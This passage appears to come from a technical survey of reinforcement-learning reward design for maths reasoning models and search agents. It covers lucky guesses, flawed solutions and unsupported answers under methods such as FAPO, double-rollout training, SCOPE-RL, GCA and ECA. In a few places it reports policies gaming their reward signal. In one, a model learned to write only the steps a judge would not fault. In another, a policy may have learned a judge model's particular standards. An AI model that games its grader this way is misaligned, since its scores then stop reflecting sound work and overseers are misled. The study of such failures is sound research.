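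| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 51.0% | 53.1% |

FAPO scored higher on all six tests, by 3.8 points on average. Ding and colleagues plot scores at checkpoints during training for the two AIME exams and GPQA-Diamond, and FAPO leads at nearly all of them, so the gain does not depend on picking a favorable checkpoint. They do not report repeated runs. Because the judge runs on separate servers while the policy generates other rollouts, training took less than 20% longer.

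Qwen3-32B found flaws in a smaller share of the FAPO model's right answers than of the baseline's. The share fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the 2025 AIME, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond is the multiple-choice test, where guessing is easiest, though the improvement there may have been smaller because the training problems were all mathematics. Qwen3-32B's judgments are also open to doubt, because it supplied the labels for the training judge and the policy may have learned to meet its particular standards. People who read 60 right answers from each model found flaws in 15 from the baseline and 9 from FAPO. This difference also favors FAPO, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

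### Are flawed solutions useful early on?

Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives help a weak model make quick progress but become harmful once the model can produce sound solutions. Their evidence comes mainly from a trial in which flawed positives earned −1, the same as wrong answers. On the 2024 AIME, the model improved more slowly at first than one trained with the ordinary reward, but it ended up well ahead.

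The later lead supports the claim that rewarding flawed solutions does harm. The slow start is harder to interpret, because the AIME score counts right answers reached by flawed reasoning, so discouraging them can lower the score without making the reasoning worse. The penalty also removes some updates. If a group had two of these flawed solutions and six wrong answers, every rollout would earn −1 and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

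Even if flawed solutions do help at first, lucky guesses may not, and Ding and colleagues did not separate lucky guesses from other flawed solutions. A solution that sets up the right equation and makes one slip contains a lot worth reinforcing, whereas a blind guess contains almost nothing.

Their test of different penalties also weakens the case for tolerating flawed answers. They express each penalty as λ, the ratio of sound to wrong answers at which training starts to discourage flawed ones. By their own formula, two of the λ values they print are the rewards for flawed answers, so the table gives the corrected values. The scores are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

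| λ | Reward for a flawed right answer | Training turns against flawed answers when | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary reward) | 1 | never | 32.1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | sound answers exceed twice the wrong ones | 34.6 |
| 1 (default) | 0 | sound answers exceed the wrong ones | 36.8 |
| 4/3 | −1/3 | sound answers exceed half the wrong ones | 39.6 |

The harshest penalty gave the best score, and the trend had not leveled off. The comparison does not include λ = 2 with the trained judge, so it does not show whether flawed answers should earn any reward early in training.

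### Rewards averaged over new endings

Qian and colleagues turned their test of repeatability into a training method, double-rollout reinforcement learning. For each rollout, they keep the first 90% of the reasoning, sample eight new endings and replace the original reward with the share that are correct. The ordinary answer checker grades the endings, so the method needs no judge.

Of the eight rollouts imagined earlier for the factor problem, one divides 54,321 by 3 and correctly answers C, one picks C blindly, one does the division but answers B, and the other five guess wrongly. Suppose the new endings come out as follows.

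| Rollout | GRPO advantage | New endings that are right | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides, answers C | +1.73 | 8 of 8 | +2.14 |
| Guesses C | +1.73 | 2 of 8 | −0.56 |
| Divides, answers B | −0.58 | 6 of 8 | +1.24 |
| Each of the five wrong guesses | −0.58 | 2 of 8 | −0.56 |

The new rewards have a mean of 0.406 and a standard deviation of 0.278. The lucky guess now gets the same penalty as the unlucky ones, and the valid division earns credit despite the wrong letter.

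That credit would also reinforce the wrong letter B. So when a rollout with a wrong answer gets a positive advantage, Qian and colleagues train on one of its correct new endings instead. They make no such swap when a correct answer gets a negative advantage, because they want to discourage right answers that follow inconclusive reasoning.

Averaging reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. A model guessing blindly among four options still has about a 3% chance of getting five or more of the eight endings right. The average reward for guessing also stays at 0.25, because new endings succeed as often as the original ones did. If derivations succeed only 10% of the time on some prompt, guessing still gets more reward on average, as it does under GRPO. FAPO can make derivation the better-rewarded approach if its penalty is large enough, whereas double-rollout training mainly reduces the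 noise in the rewards.

#### Results on mathematics and code

Qian and colleagues trained the two models from their repeatability test on the DAPO mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on programming problems. They also ran GRPO with 128 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, to match the total number of new endings their method uses per prompt.

| Model | Training | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
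|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | None | 89.6% | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| | GRPO | 91.5% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| | GRPO, large groups | 91.9% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| | Double-rollout | 95.4% | 74.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 | None | 87.1% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| | GRPO | 89.0% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| | GRPO, large groups | 87.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| | Double-rollout | 90.0% | 76.8% | 72.1% |

On the 2026 AIME, double-rollout training beat GRPO by 3.9 points for Nemotron and 1.0 for Qwen3. An AIME year has 30 problems, so these gains are about 1.2 and 0.3 problems. Qwen3 had probably already been trained on the DAPO problems, which could explain its smaller gain. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, double-rollout training did best for both models on version 5. On version 6, GRPO with large groups beat it by 2.0 points for Qwen3, and ordinary GRPO beat it by 0.2 for Nemotron.

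Qian and colleagues chose each mathematics checkpoint by its combined score on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME, and each programming checkpoint by its combined score on the two LiveCodeBench versions. They report results on these same tests, so every trained score is probably somewhat too high. Each method had this advantage, but a lead of a point or less could easily come from the choice of checkpoint.

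The eight endings roughly double the sampling in each step. GRPO with large groups requires eight times as much sampling per step as ordinary GRPO, so simply adding more rollouts was less effective in most of these comparisons. Double-rollout runs tended to peak sooner, after 30, 18, 16 and 30 steps in the four settings, compared with 30, 45, 44 and 45 for GRPO. If each double-rollout step counts as two, these runs used less total sampling than GRPO to reach their peak in two settings and more in the other two.

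#### Where to cut and how many endings to sample

Further runs with Nemotron varied how much of the reasoning was kept. Keeping 50%, 75% or 90% gave scores between 93.8% and 95.4% on the 2026 AIME. Keeping 99%, which often leaves the answer in the text, gave 90.6%, no better than GRPO. Keeping 25% or less made the model worse than it was before training, probably because GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the noise in estimates made so early in the reasoning.

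The method reached 94.6% with two endings per rollout, compared with 95.4% with eight and 95.2% with sixteen, so a version that uses less compute might keep most of the benefit. The method penalizes lucky guesses, credits good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, and substitutes correct endings. None of these runs separates the effects of these changes, so the gain can't be attributed to penalizing lucky guesses alone.

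Resampling seems to help when a developer also wants short answers, even though short successes tend to be the least repeatable. Qian and colleagues gave a brevity bonus only to rollouts that had a positive advantage after resampling. These runs reached better combinations of accuracy and length than GRPO with a length penalty, although all their checkpoints averaged at least 20,000 tokens per AIME problem.

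### What each check lets through

Double-rollout training has the same weaknesses as the repeatability test it is based on. It can still give full reward to habitual shortcuts, answers stated before the cut, and answers recalled from earlier training.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* examines solutions that jump to the right answer without deriving it. The researchers had the model answer those problems without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems, compared with 63% for problems where the solution had some other flaw. The researchers suspect the model had memorized the answers. Sampling new endings for these solutions would probably produce many of the same answers, but a judge could notice the missing derivation.

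*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests a reward meant to discourage the model from settling on an answer before it reasons. The method cuts the reasoning off at regular intervals and compares the model's probability of giving its final answer at each point with its probability after the full reasoning. If the answer was fixed from the start, these probabilities barely differ and the bonus is close to zero. Another version filters the answer out of the reasoning, then gives a bonus of 1 if a second model draws the same answer from what remains whether or not it sees the question.

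Both bonuses improved the measures of reasoning, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. The second bonus also applies to wrong answers. With the weight that worked best, a wrong answer with self-contained reasoning earns a total reward of 1, the same as a right answer with unsupported reasoning, so training does not favor the right answer.

A judge brings a different risk, because the policy can learn what the judge accepts. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of steps before the first detected error, the model learned to write only the steps it was confident about, and its progress stalled after early gains. FAPO's single deduction offers less to exploit, but a policy could still lower the risk of a deduction by writing less that a judge might fault. Qian and colleagues cite this danger as a reason to rely on the answer checker alone.

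*Curing Miracle Steps* relied most heavily on a judge. It replaced the answer check with a score from 0 to 10, assigned by a trained 4-billion-parameter model using a separate list of criteria for each problem. The rest of the training matched an answer-only run. On the 2024 AIME, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Unexplained jumps to the answer fell from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the longer solutions gave more chances for small mistakes.

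Of the right-answer solutions that the scoring model gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions, although a comparison with human verdicts found no bias towards the new method. Discouraging lucky guesses probably explains only part of the gain, because a graded score also distinguishes better from worse attempts when all of them are wrong, and the criteria pass on some of a stronger model's knowledge.

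### Sub-questions with checkable answers

A program can check intermediate results if the prompt asks for them separately. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model to break hard problems into sub-questions with known answers, and kept those answers hidden from the policy. When fewer than half of the policy's eight attempts at a problem succeed, the policy tries again with the sub-questions included in the prompt. Half of the reward depends on the share of sub-questions it answers correctly before its first mistake. It earns the other half only if every sub-answer and the final answer are right.

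Suppose there are four sub-questions, and a rollout gets the first two right, misses the third and then guesses the final answer correctly. It earns 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, the same as it would have earned with a wrong final answer. A lucky final guess therefore adds no reward unless the policy has answered all the earlier questions correctly. The rule applies to problems with low success rates, where GRPO gives each right answer the most weight.

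In a second stage, the policy trains on the original problems again. A judge labels each step in solutions that reach the right answer as useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking or wrong, and the reward favors solutions with a high share of useful steps. Solutions with wrong answers get no reward. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on two sets of problems and ran ordinary GRPO for as many optimizer updates as the two stages combined. The table shows average accuracy on four tests.

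| Training | DAPO problems | Big-Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.80% | 53.58% |
| Sub-question stage only | 65.86% | 62.36% |
| Both stages | 66.35% | 64.79% |

Most of the gain came from the sub-questions. The judge stage added only 0.5 and 2.4 points, and some of that may come from the extra training. The judge stage also raised the share of useful steps and shortened the solutions. A variant in which the judge gave each solution one overall score finished at 63.98% on the DAPO problems, below the checkpoint it started from.

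When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the sub-question reward one at a time, removing the requirement that all earlier sub-answers be right made the largest difference. This is consistent with the idea that rewarding unearned right answers does harm, though the requirement also teaches the policy to solve the problem in order. The comparison with GRPO isn't fully matched, because the sub-questions supply information from a stronger model and the repeated attempts require more sampling. On GPQA, the only multiple-choice test of the four, the complete method beat GRPO by 4.6 points after training on DAPO and by 11.6 after training on Big-Math.

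## Search agents that reach the right answer by unsound routes

In SCOPE-RL, a stronger model had to write sub-questions before a program could check intermediate results. A search agent's rollout already includes retrieved passages that a program can check, but the usual reward doesn't take them into account.

### Three routes to one castle

In the set-up that *Search-R1* (2025) made standard, the model writes reasoning and a search query, and a retrieval program adds matching passages to the text. This repeats until the model answers or runs out of turns. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches an accepted one, ignoring details such as capitalization and punctuation. The training loss excludes the retrieved passages.

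Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, print a rollout for a question about the castle in the birthplace of the performer of *The Speckless Sky*. The answer is Casa Loma, in Toronto. The agent proceeded as follows:

1. It searched for the whole question at once and got passages about unrelated castles.
2. It searched for the performer and learned that the work is an album by Jane Siberry.
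3. It searched twice for her birthplace and got articles about other people.
4. It settled for "Canada" and searched for well-known castles there.
5. A passage mentioning Casa Loma came back, but the rollout hit its turn limit before the agent could answer.

With one more turn, the agent might have answered "Casa Loma" and earned the full reward without ever learning where Siberry was born.

In a group of eight rollouts, three might give that answer. One identifies Siberry, finds that she was born in Toronto, and finds the castle there. Another retrieves nothing useful and answers Casa Loma from memory. The third mistakes the performer for Neil Young, who was also born in Toronto, and so finds the same castle. GRPO gives all three an advantage of +1.29 and SignBalance gives all three +1, so neither method rewards the sound route more than the other two. Each of the five wrong rollouts gets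 −0.77 under GRPO, including any that found all the right passages and then misread them.

An agent that answers from memory may actually know the answer. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent said that the Earth orbits the Sun counterclockwise, although no retrieved passage gave the direction. The model may well have known this, but a random guess between the two directions would be right half the time, and nothing in the rollout shows whether it knew or guessed.

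### Whether more searches bring more luck

Wang and colleagues are concerned about search agents because a larger search budget allows more sequences of searches that end in the same correct answer. They conclude that the guess rate can be sizeable. But their definition of the guess rate for search agents includes the probability of reaching the right answer through any sequence of searches, so it counts sound routes as guesses.

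Many routes to a correct answer are legitimate. Ten differently worded queries may all bring up the same article on Jane Siberry, and an agent that answers from that article is not guessing, whichever query it used. A larger search budget can also reduce the share of correct answers that are guesses. Suppose each search has a 30% chance of finding the needed passage, and the agent always answers correctly once it has the passage but otherwise guesses correctly 10% of the time. With one search, guesses make up 19% of its correct answers. With four independent searches, it finds the passage 76% of the time, and guesses make up 3% of its correct answers.

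How often the agent is right without adequate evidence depends mostly on the question. A blind guess at the name of a castle almost never succeeds, but a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Liu and colleagues found that 6.06% of the training questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require combining facts from several articles, have yes-or-no answers. Other questions ask which of two people lived longer, which can also be guessed correctly half the time.

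### SignBalance on search tasks

Wang and colleagues tested SignBalance by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make up to four searches per question. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. Most questions in the first three tests are about single facts, while the other three tests require combining facts.

| Method | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
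| Search-R1 | 39.20 | 59.22 | 38.91 | 36.16 | 27.58 | 14.94 | 36.00 |
| StepSearch | 36.84 | 57.51 | 36.41 | 36.31 | 32.05 | 19.53 | 36.44 |
| SignBalance | 39.25 | 59.30 | 39.00 | 36.55 | 35.20 | 17.50 | 37.80 |

SignBalance has the best average, 1.80 points above Search-R1. Its 7.62-point lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA accounts for 71% of that gain, and its lead on MuSiQue accounts for most of the rest. It leads by 0.05 to 0.39 points on the other four tests. ZeroSearch, another method in the comparison, scored 34.90% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, almost the same as SignBalance.

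They say that all methods used the same retriever and test settings, and that only the advantage formula differed. The second claim can't be right for the whole table, because *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists StepSearch as using Proximal Policy Optimization with rewards for individual steps, and ZeroSearch as training on a simulated search engine. The training data differed too. *StepSearch* (2025) used about 19,000 questions from MuSiQue, while Search-R1 used 170,000 from NQ and HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues credit step rewards for StepSearch's lead on MuSiQue, but training on MuSiQue is at least as likely a reason. Even Search-R1 may not be a GRPO baseline here, since *ORBIT* (2026) describes it as trained with Proximal Policy Optimization.

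Wang and colleagues do not say that they retrained any of these systems, and they report no repeated runs. The table also lacks a plain GRPO run with everything else held fixed, which their mathematics experiments included.

Baseline scores also vary widely between papers. For a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, Wang and colleagues give 27.58%, while *StepSearch* gives 31.2%. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026), by a different team, Wang, Wang and colleagues, lists a published score of 40.1%. The lowest and highest figures differ by more than SignBalance's lead, and the highest is above SignBalance's own score. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) argues more generally that custom set-ups in this field obscure which changes improve performance.

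The evidence-based study also trained the same 7B model with plain GRPO, allowing three searches. That model averages 38.79% on the six tests in the table, about one percentage point above SignBalance. The training data and test procedures differed, so this doesn't show that GRPO is the better formula, but it is hard to attribute SignBalance's average to less guessing when plain GRPO scores as high.

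That study's comparison of GRPO with RLOO is more direct evidence about the weight given to rare successes, because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so gives them less extra weight. With the same questions and the same number of rollouts, RLOO scored 2.74 points higher than GRPO with the 7B model and 1.76 points lower with a 3B model, averaged over seven tests. If the extra weight consistently did harm on search tasks, RLOO should have scored higher with both models, though these appear to be single runs.

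### How many right answers lacked support

Liu and colleagues measured how often the retrieved text supported correct answers. They counted an answer as supported if any passage the agent retrieved contained an accepted answer, ignoring capitalization. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before reinforcement learning, after ordinary Search-R1 training, and after training with their method, Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA). The table shows the share of correct answers without support.

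| Test | Before training | Search-R1 | GCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 10.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| TriviaQA | 13.9% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| PopQA | 12.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| HotpotQA | 23.2% | 20.7% | 6.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 53.3% | 44.9% | 20.8% |
| MuSiQue | 11.7% | 28.2% | 1.6% |
| Bamboogle | 16.0% | 57.1% | 4.0% |

They emphasize the rise on Bamboogle, but that test has only 125 questions. The percentages come from 4 unsupported answers out of 25 before training and 20 out of 35 afterwards. MuSiQue, with 2,417 questions, is better evidence that ordinary training can increase reliance on memory or guesses. The unsupported share fell on the other five tests, so outcome-only training doesn't push agents towards unsupported answers in general.

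The paper's overall figures for supported answers are 76.9% with Search-R1 and 93.4% with GCA. It multiplies the average retrieval rate by the average accuracy after successful retrieval, which is not the same as averaging the results. Averaging the rates of supported and correct answers over the seven tests gives shares of about 82% and 95%. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same calculation gives about 94% with Search-R1 and 95% with GCA, so it had little room to improve.

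The test for support can be wrong in both directions. It can count a "yes" inferred from two biographies as unsupported, because the word may not appear in either. It can also find support where there isn't enough evidence. If the question is whether Horace Lawson Hunley or Ernst Ziehm lived longer, retrieving an article on Ziehm is enough to count as support because it contains the answer string "Ernst Ziehm", even if the agent never learns when Hunley died. Liu and colleagues checked the matcher on the annotated evidence for HotpotQA, and it missed only 0.04% of answers once they excluded yes-or-no questions, but this check doesn't measure how often the matcher finds false support.

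Unsupported answers also made up little of the training signal. In the training logs, correct answers without support accounted for 2% to 3% of all rollouts. Liu and colleagues separately sampled rollouts on the test questions at four stages of a Search-R1 run. Unsupported answers accounted for 8% to 13% of the tokens in correct rollouts, with no steady trend. Searches made after the answer had turned up accounted for 23% to 29%, so wasted searches in otherwise supported rollouts were the larger source of undeserved credit.

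### Separate credit for searching and answering

GCA starts from an identity for the total advantage of the rollouts that retrieved the answer:

total advantage = G × h(1 − h) × gap / standard deviation

Here h is the share of rollouts that retrieved the answer, and the gap is their accuracy minus that of the others. In a group of eight, suppose four rollouts retrieve the answer and three of those are right, while one of the other four is right. The gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the total is +2. If three of the other four had been right from memory, the gap and the total would both be zero. As in the earlier comparison of reasoning with guessing, searching gains credit only to the extent that it makes a correct answer more likely.

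The total can be low because the model already knows the answer, in which case search arguably deserves no credit, but it can also be low because the agent finds the evidence and misuses it. Of the search tokens leading up to the first passage with the answer, 38% to 51% were in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. Ordinary training penalizes those searches along with the mistake.

GCA leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage of each token:

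new advantage = A + 0.2 × |A| × k × c

A is the usual advantage. The coefficient k depends on the type of rollout and on whether the token belongs to a useful search, a redundant search or the final answer. The factor c varies by token between 0 and 0.5, and is larger for uncertain choices when k is positive and for confident choices when k is negative. The adjustment therefore changes an advantage by at most 10% and never reverses its sign.

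The next table shows the effect of the largest possible adjustments on the imagined group of eight with three right answers. The usual advantages are +1.29 for a right answer and −0.77 for a wrong one.

| Rollout | Searches up to the first hit | Other searches | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, answer retrieved | +1.36 | +1.28 | +1.42 |
| Right, answer available but not retrieved | none | +1.27 | +1.28 |
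| Wrong, answer retrieved | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.85 |
| Wrong, answer not retrieved | none | −0.77 | −0.77 |

An unsupported right answer loses at most 1% of its credit, and the searches before it lose at most 2%. The answer still gets about 90% as much credit as a supported one. GCA excludes the unsupported rollout from the update if queries built from the accepted answers also fail to find a passage containing any of those answers, on the grounds that the agent had nothing to find.

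The rollout that mistook the performer for Neil Young would count as fully supported, because it retrieved a passage naming Casa Loma. GCA would raise the credit for its searches and its answer. The rule also treats every well-formed search up to the first hit as useful, even if it failed, and every later search as redundant. On the question about lifespans, an agent that looked up Ziehm first would lose credit for looking up Hunley afterward.

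#### Results for GCA

Liu and colleagues trained on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, with five rollouts per question, and reran Search-R1 in the same set-up. Across the seven tests, the 3B model averaged 37.36% accuracy with Search-R1 and 43.06% with GCA. The 30B model, trained with a variant of GRPO that clips whole rollouts instead of tokens, averaged 46.29% with Search-R1 and 52.59% with GCA. The GCA figures are averages over three seeds, but Liu and colleagues report no seed variation for Search-R1. GCA also used a stronger penalty for drift, but giving Search-R1 the same penalty lowered its score slightly.

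Most of the improvement came from better searching. The 3B agent retrieved the answer on 64.7% of questions, up from 45.8%, while its accuracy on the questions where it retrieved the answer stayed at 66%. Averaged over the tests, supported correct answers rose from about 32% of questions to 44%, and unsupported ones fell from 7% to 2%. Agents that search better have fewer occasions to guess, so unsupported correct answers can fall even without a penalty on guessing.

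The ablations (runs with one part removed) fit this reading. When GCA treated useful and redundant searches alike, the average fell to 40.31%. Replacing the token-by-token factor with a constant gave an average of 42.01%. Liu and colleagues did not test removing only the reduced credit for unsupported answers, but a reduction of 1% or 2% seems unlikely to explain much of a 5.7-point gain.

It is surprising that such small adjustments had so large an effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the bonus for useful searches, which is never negative and so adds up across rollouts where the ordinary credit cancels out. Their sensitivity tests also suggest considerable noise. Halving every k and replacing 0.2 with 0.1 are mathematically the same change, since both halve the adjustment, but the resulting 3B models scored 41.23% and 43.72%. With the 30B model, reducing every k by a quarter lowered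 the score by 4.6 points, and raising it by a quarter lowered the score by 5.8. The gains over Search-R1 are larger than the gap between the two 3B models, but their exact size is uncertain.

### Credit for the documents found

Evidence-Based Credit Assignment (ECA), the method in Wen Wang and colleagues' study, scores documents by how much they help the model predict the right answer. After each search, a frozen copy of the current model receives the question and all the documents found so far, but none of the agent's reasoning or queries. The score is the average log-probability this copy gives to the tokens of the reference answer. If the copy also received the reasoning, the agent could raise the score by mentioning likely answers there.

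In the better-performing version, ECA-Horizon, the credit for a search is the score after the last search minus the score just before the search in question, divided by 6. Suppose the score starts at −8 and is −4, −7 and −7 after the three searches. The raw credits are then:

- first search: (−7 + 8)/6 = +0.17
- second search: (−7 + 4)/6 = −0.50
- third search: (−7 + 7)/6 = 0

Another version, ECA-Step, limits each change in score to 2 points before adding up the remaining changes. The first search gets no credit, because the rise of 4 and the fall of 3 are both cut to 2 and cancel out. Looking ahead to the final score lets a search earn credit for a document that only helps later, such as the one identifying Jane Siberry.

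ECA then splits the group of eight at random into two halves and compares each rollout's credit with the mean and standard deviation of the other half, so that a rare, very useful search doesn't raise its own baseline. A search that returns only documents already seen can't earn positive credit. ECA limits the result to between −0.2 and +0.2 and adds it to the ordinary advantage of the search query and the reasoning just before it.

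Final-answer tokens keep their ordinary advantage, so an answer recalled from memory earns as much credit as a supported one. The useless searches that preceded it can lose at most 0.2 of their 1.29 advantage. ECA would probably reward the searches based on Neil Young too, since a passage about a castle in Toronto makes "Casa Loma" more likely regardless of how the agent reached the passage.

ECA helps most in groups where every answer is wrong and GRPO provides no learning signal. With the 3B model, 3,285 of the 8,192 training groups were like this, and ECA produced some credit in 97.8% of them. This matters for lucky guesses because if one rollout in such a group had guessed the right answer, GRPO alone would have given positive credit only to that rollout and penalized good searches in the others.

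#### Results for ECA

The GRPO baseline used the same questions, rollouts and optimizer settings, with the evidence credit set to zero. The table gives average exact-match accuracy over the seven tests.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.75% | 29.93% |
| GRPO | 37.19% | 37.82% |
| RLOO | 35.43% | 40.56% |
| ECA-Step | 38.05% | 41.65% |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22% | 42.62% |

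ECA-Horizon scored 1.03 points higher than GRPO with the 3B model and 4.80 points higher with the 7B model. But RLOO, which uses no evidence, also beat GRPO at 7B, so the GRPO run may have been a weak baseline. Wen Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the 3B gain is small enough to be due to chance.

The results seem to depend on which part of the rollout receives credit. When ECA-Step credited only the query and not the reasoning before it, the 3B model's average fell to 35.27%, below GRPO's, even though 98% of the all-wrong groups still received some credit. Spreading the credit for the first search over the whole rollout gave an average of 36.42%.

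Ordinary GRPO training also taught the 3B agent to waste searches. It always used its full budget of three, and the share of rollouts with a repeated query rose from 23.9% before training to 42.4% after. Under ECA-Horizon, the share was 24.8%. But the 7B agent repeated queries in only 0.7% of rollouts under GRPO and 8.4% under ECA-Horizon, so fewer repeats can't explain the larger gain at 7B. The study did not measure how many correct answers lacked retrieved support.

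### Checking the steps in between

Both methods look for signs of the final answer in the documents, so neither can catch a wrong intermediate step that happens to lead to it. Other methods use more information about the route. StepSearch rewards finding the documents that annotators marked as necessary and penalizes repeated searches. In its paper's tests with a 7B model, it scored 22.6% on MuSiQue, compared with 18.4% for ReSearch, which was trained on the same questions without step rewards. ReSearch scored higher on Bamboogle, 42.4% to 40.0%.

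PiCA (Wen Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish the pivotal searches in a rollout from the others. It trains a reward model on rollouts with the pivotal steps marked, then credits each step for its progress towards success, given the steps before it. KnowGPO (2026) uses a language model to check whether the agent has established each of several facts that the question requires. If one of those facts were that Jane Siberry performed *The Speckless Sky*, the check could expose the rollout that reached the right castle through Neil Young instead. KnowGPO needs someone to list the facts in advance and a model to judge them reliably, whereas GCA and ECA need only the reference answer.
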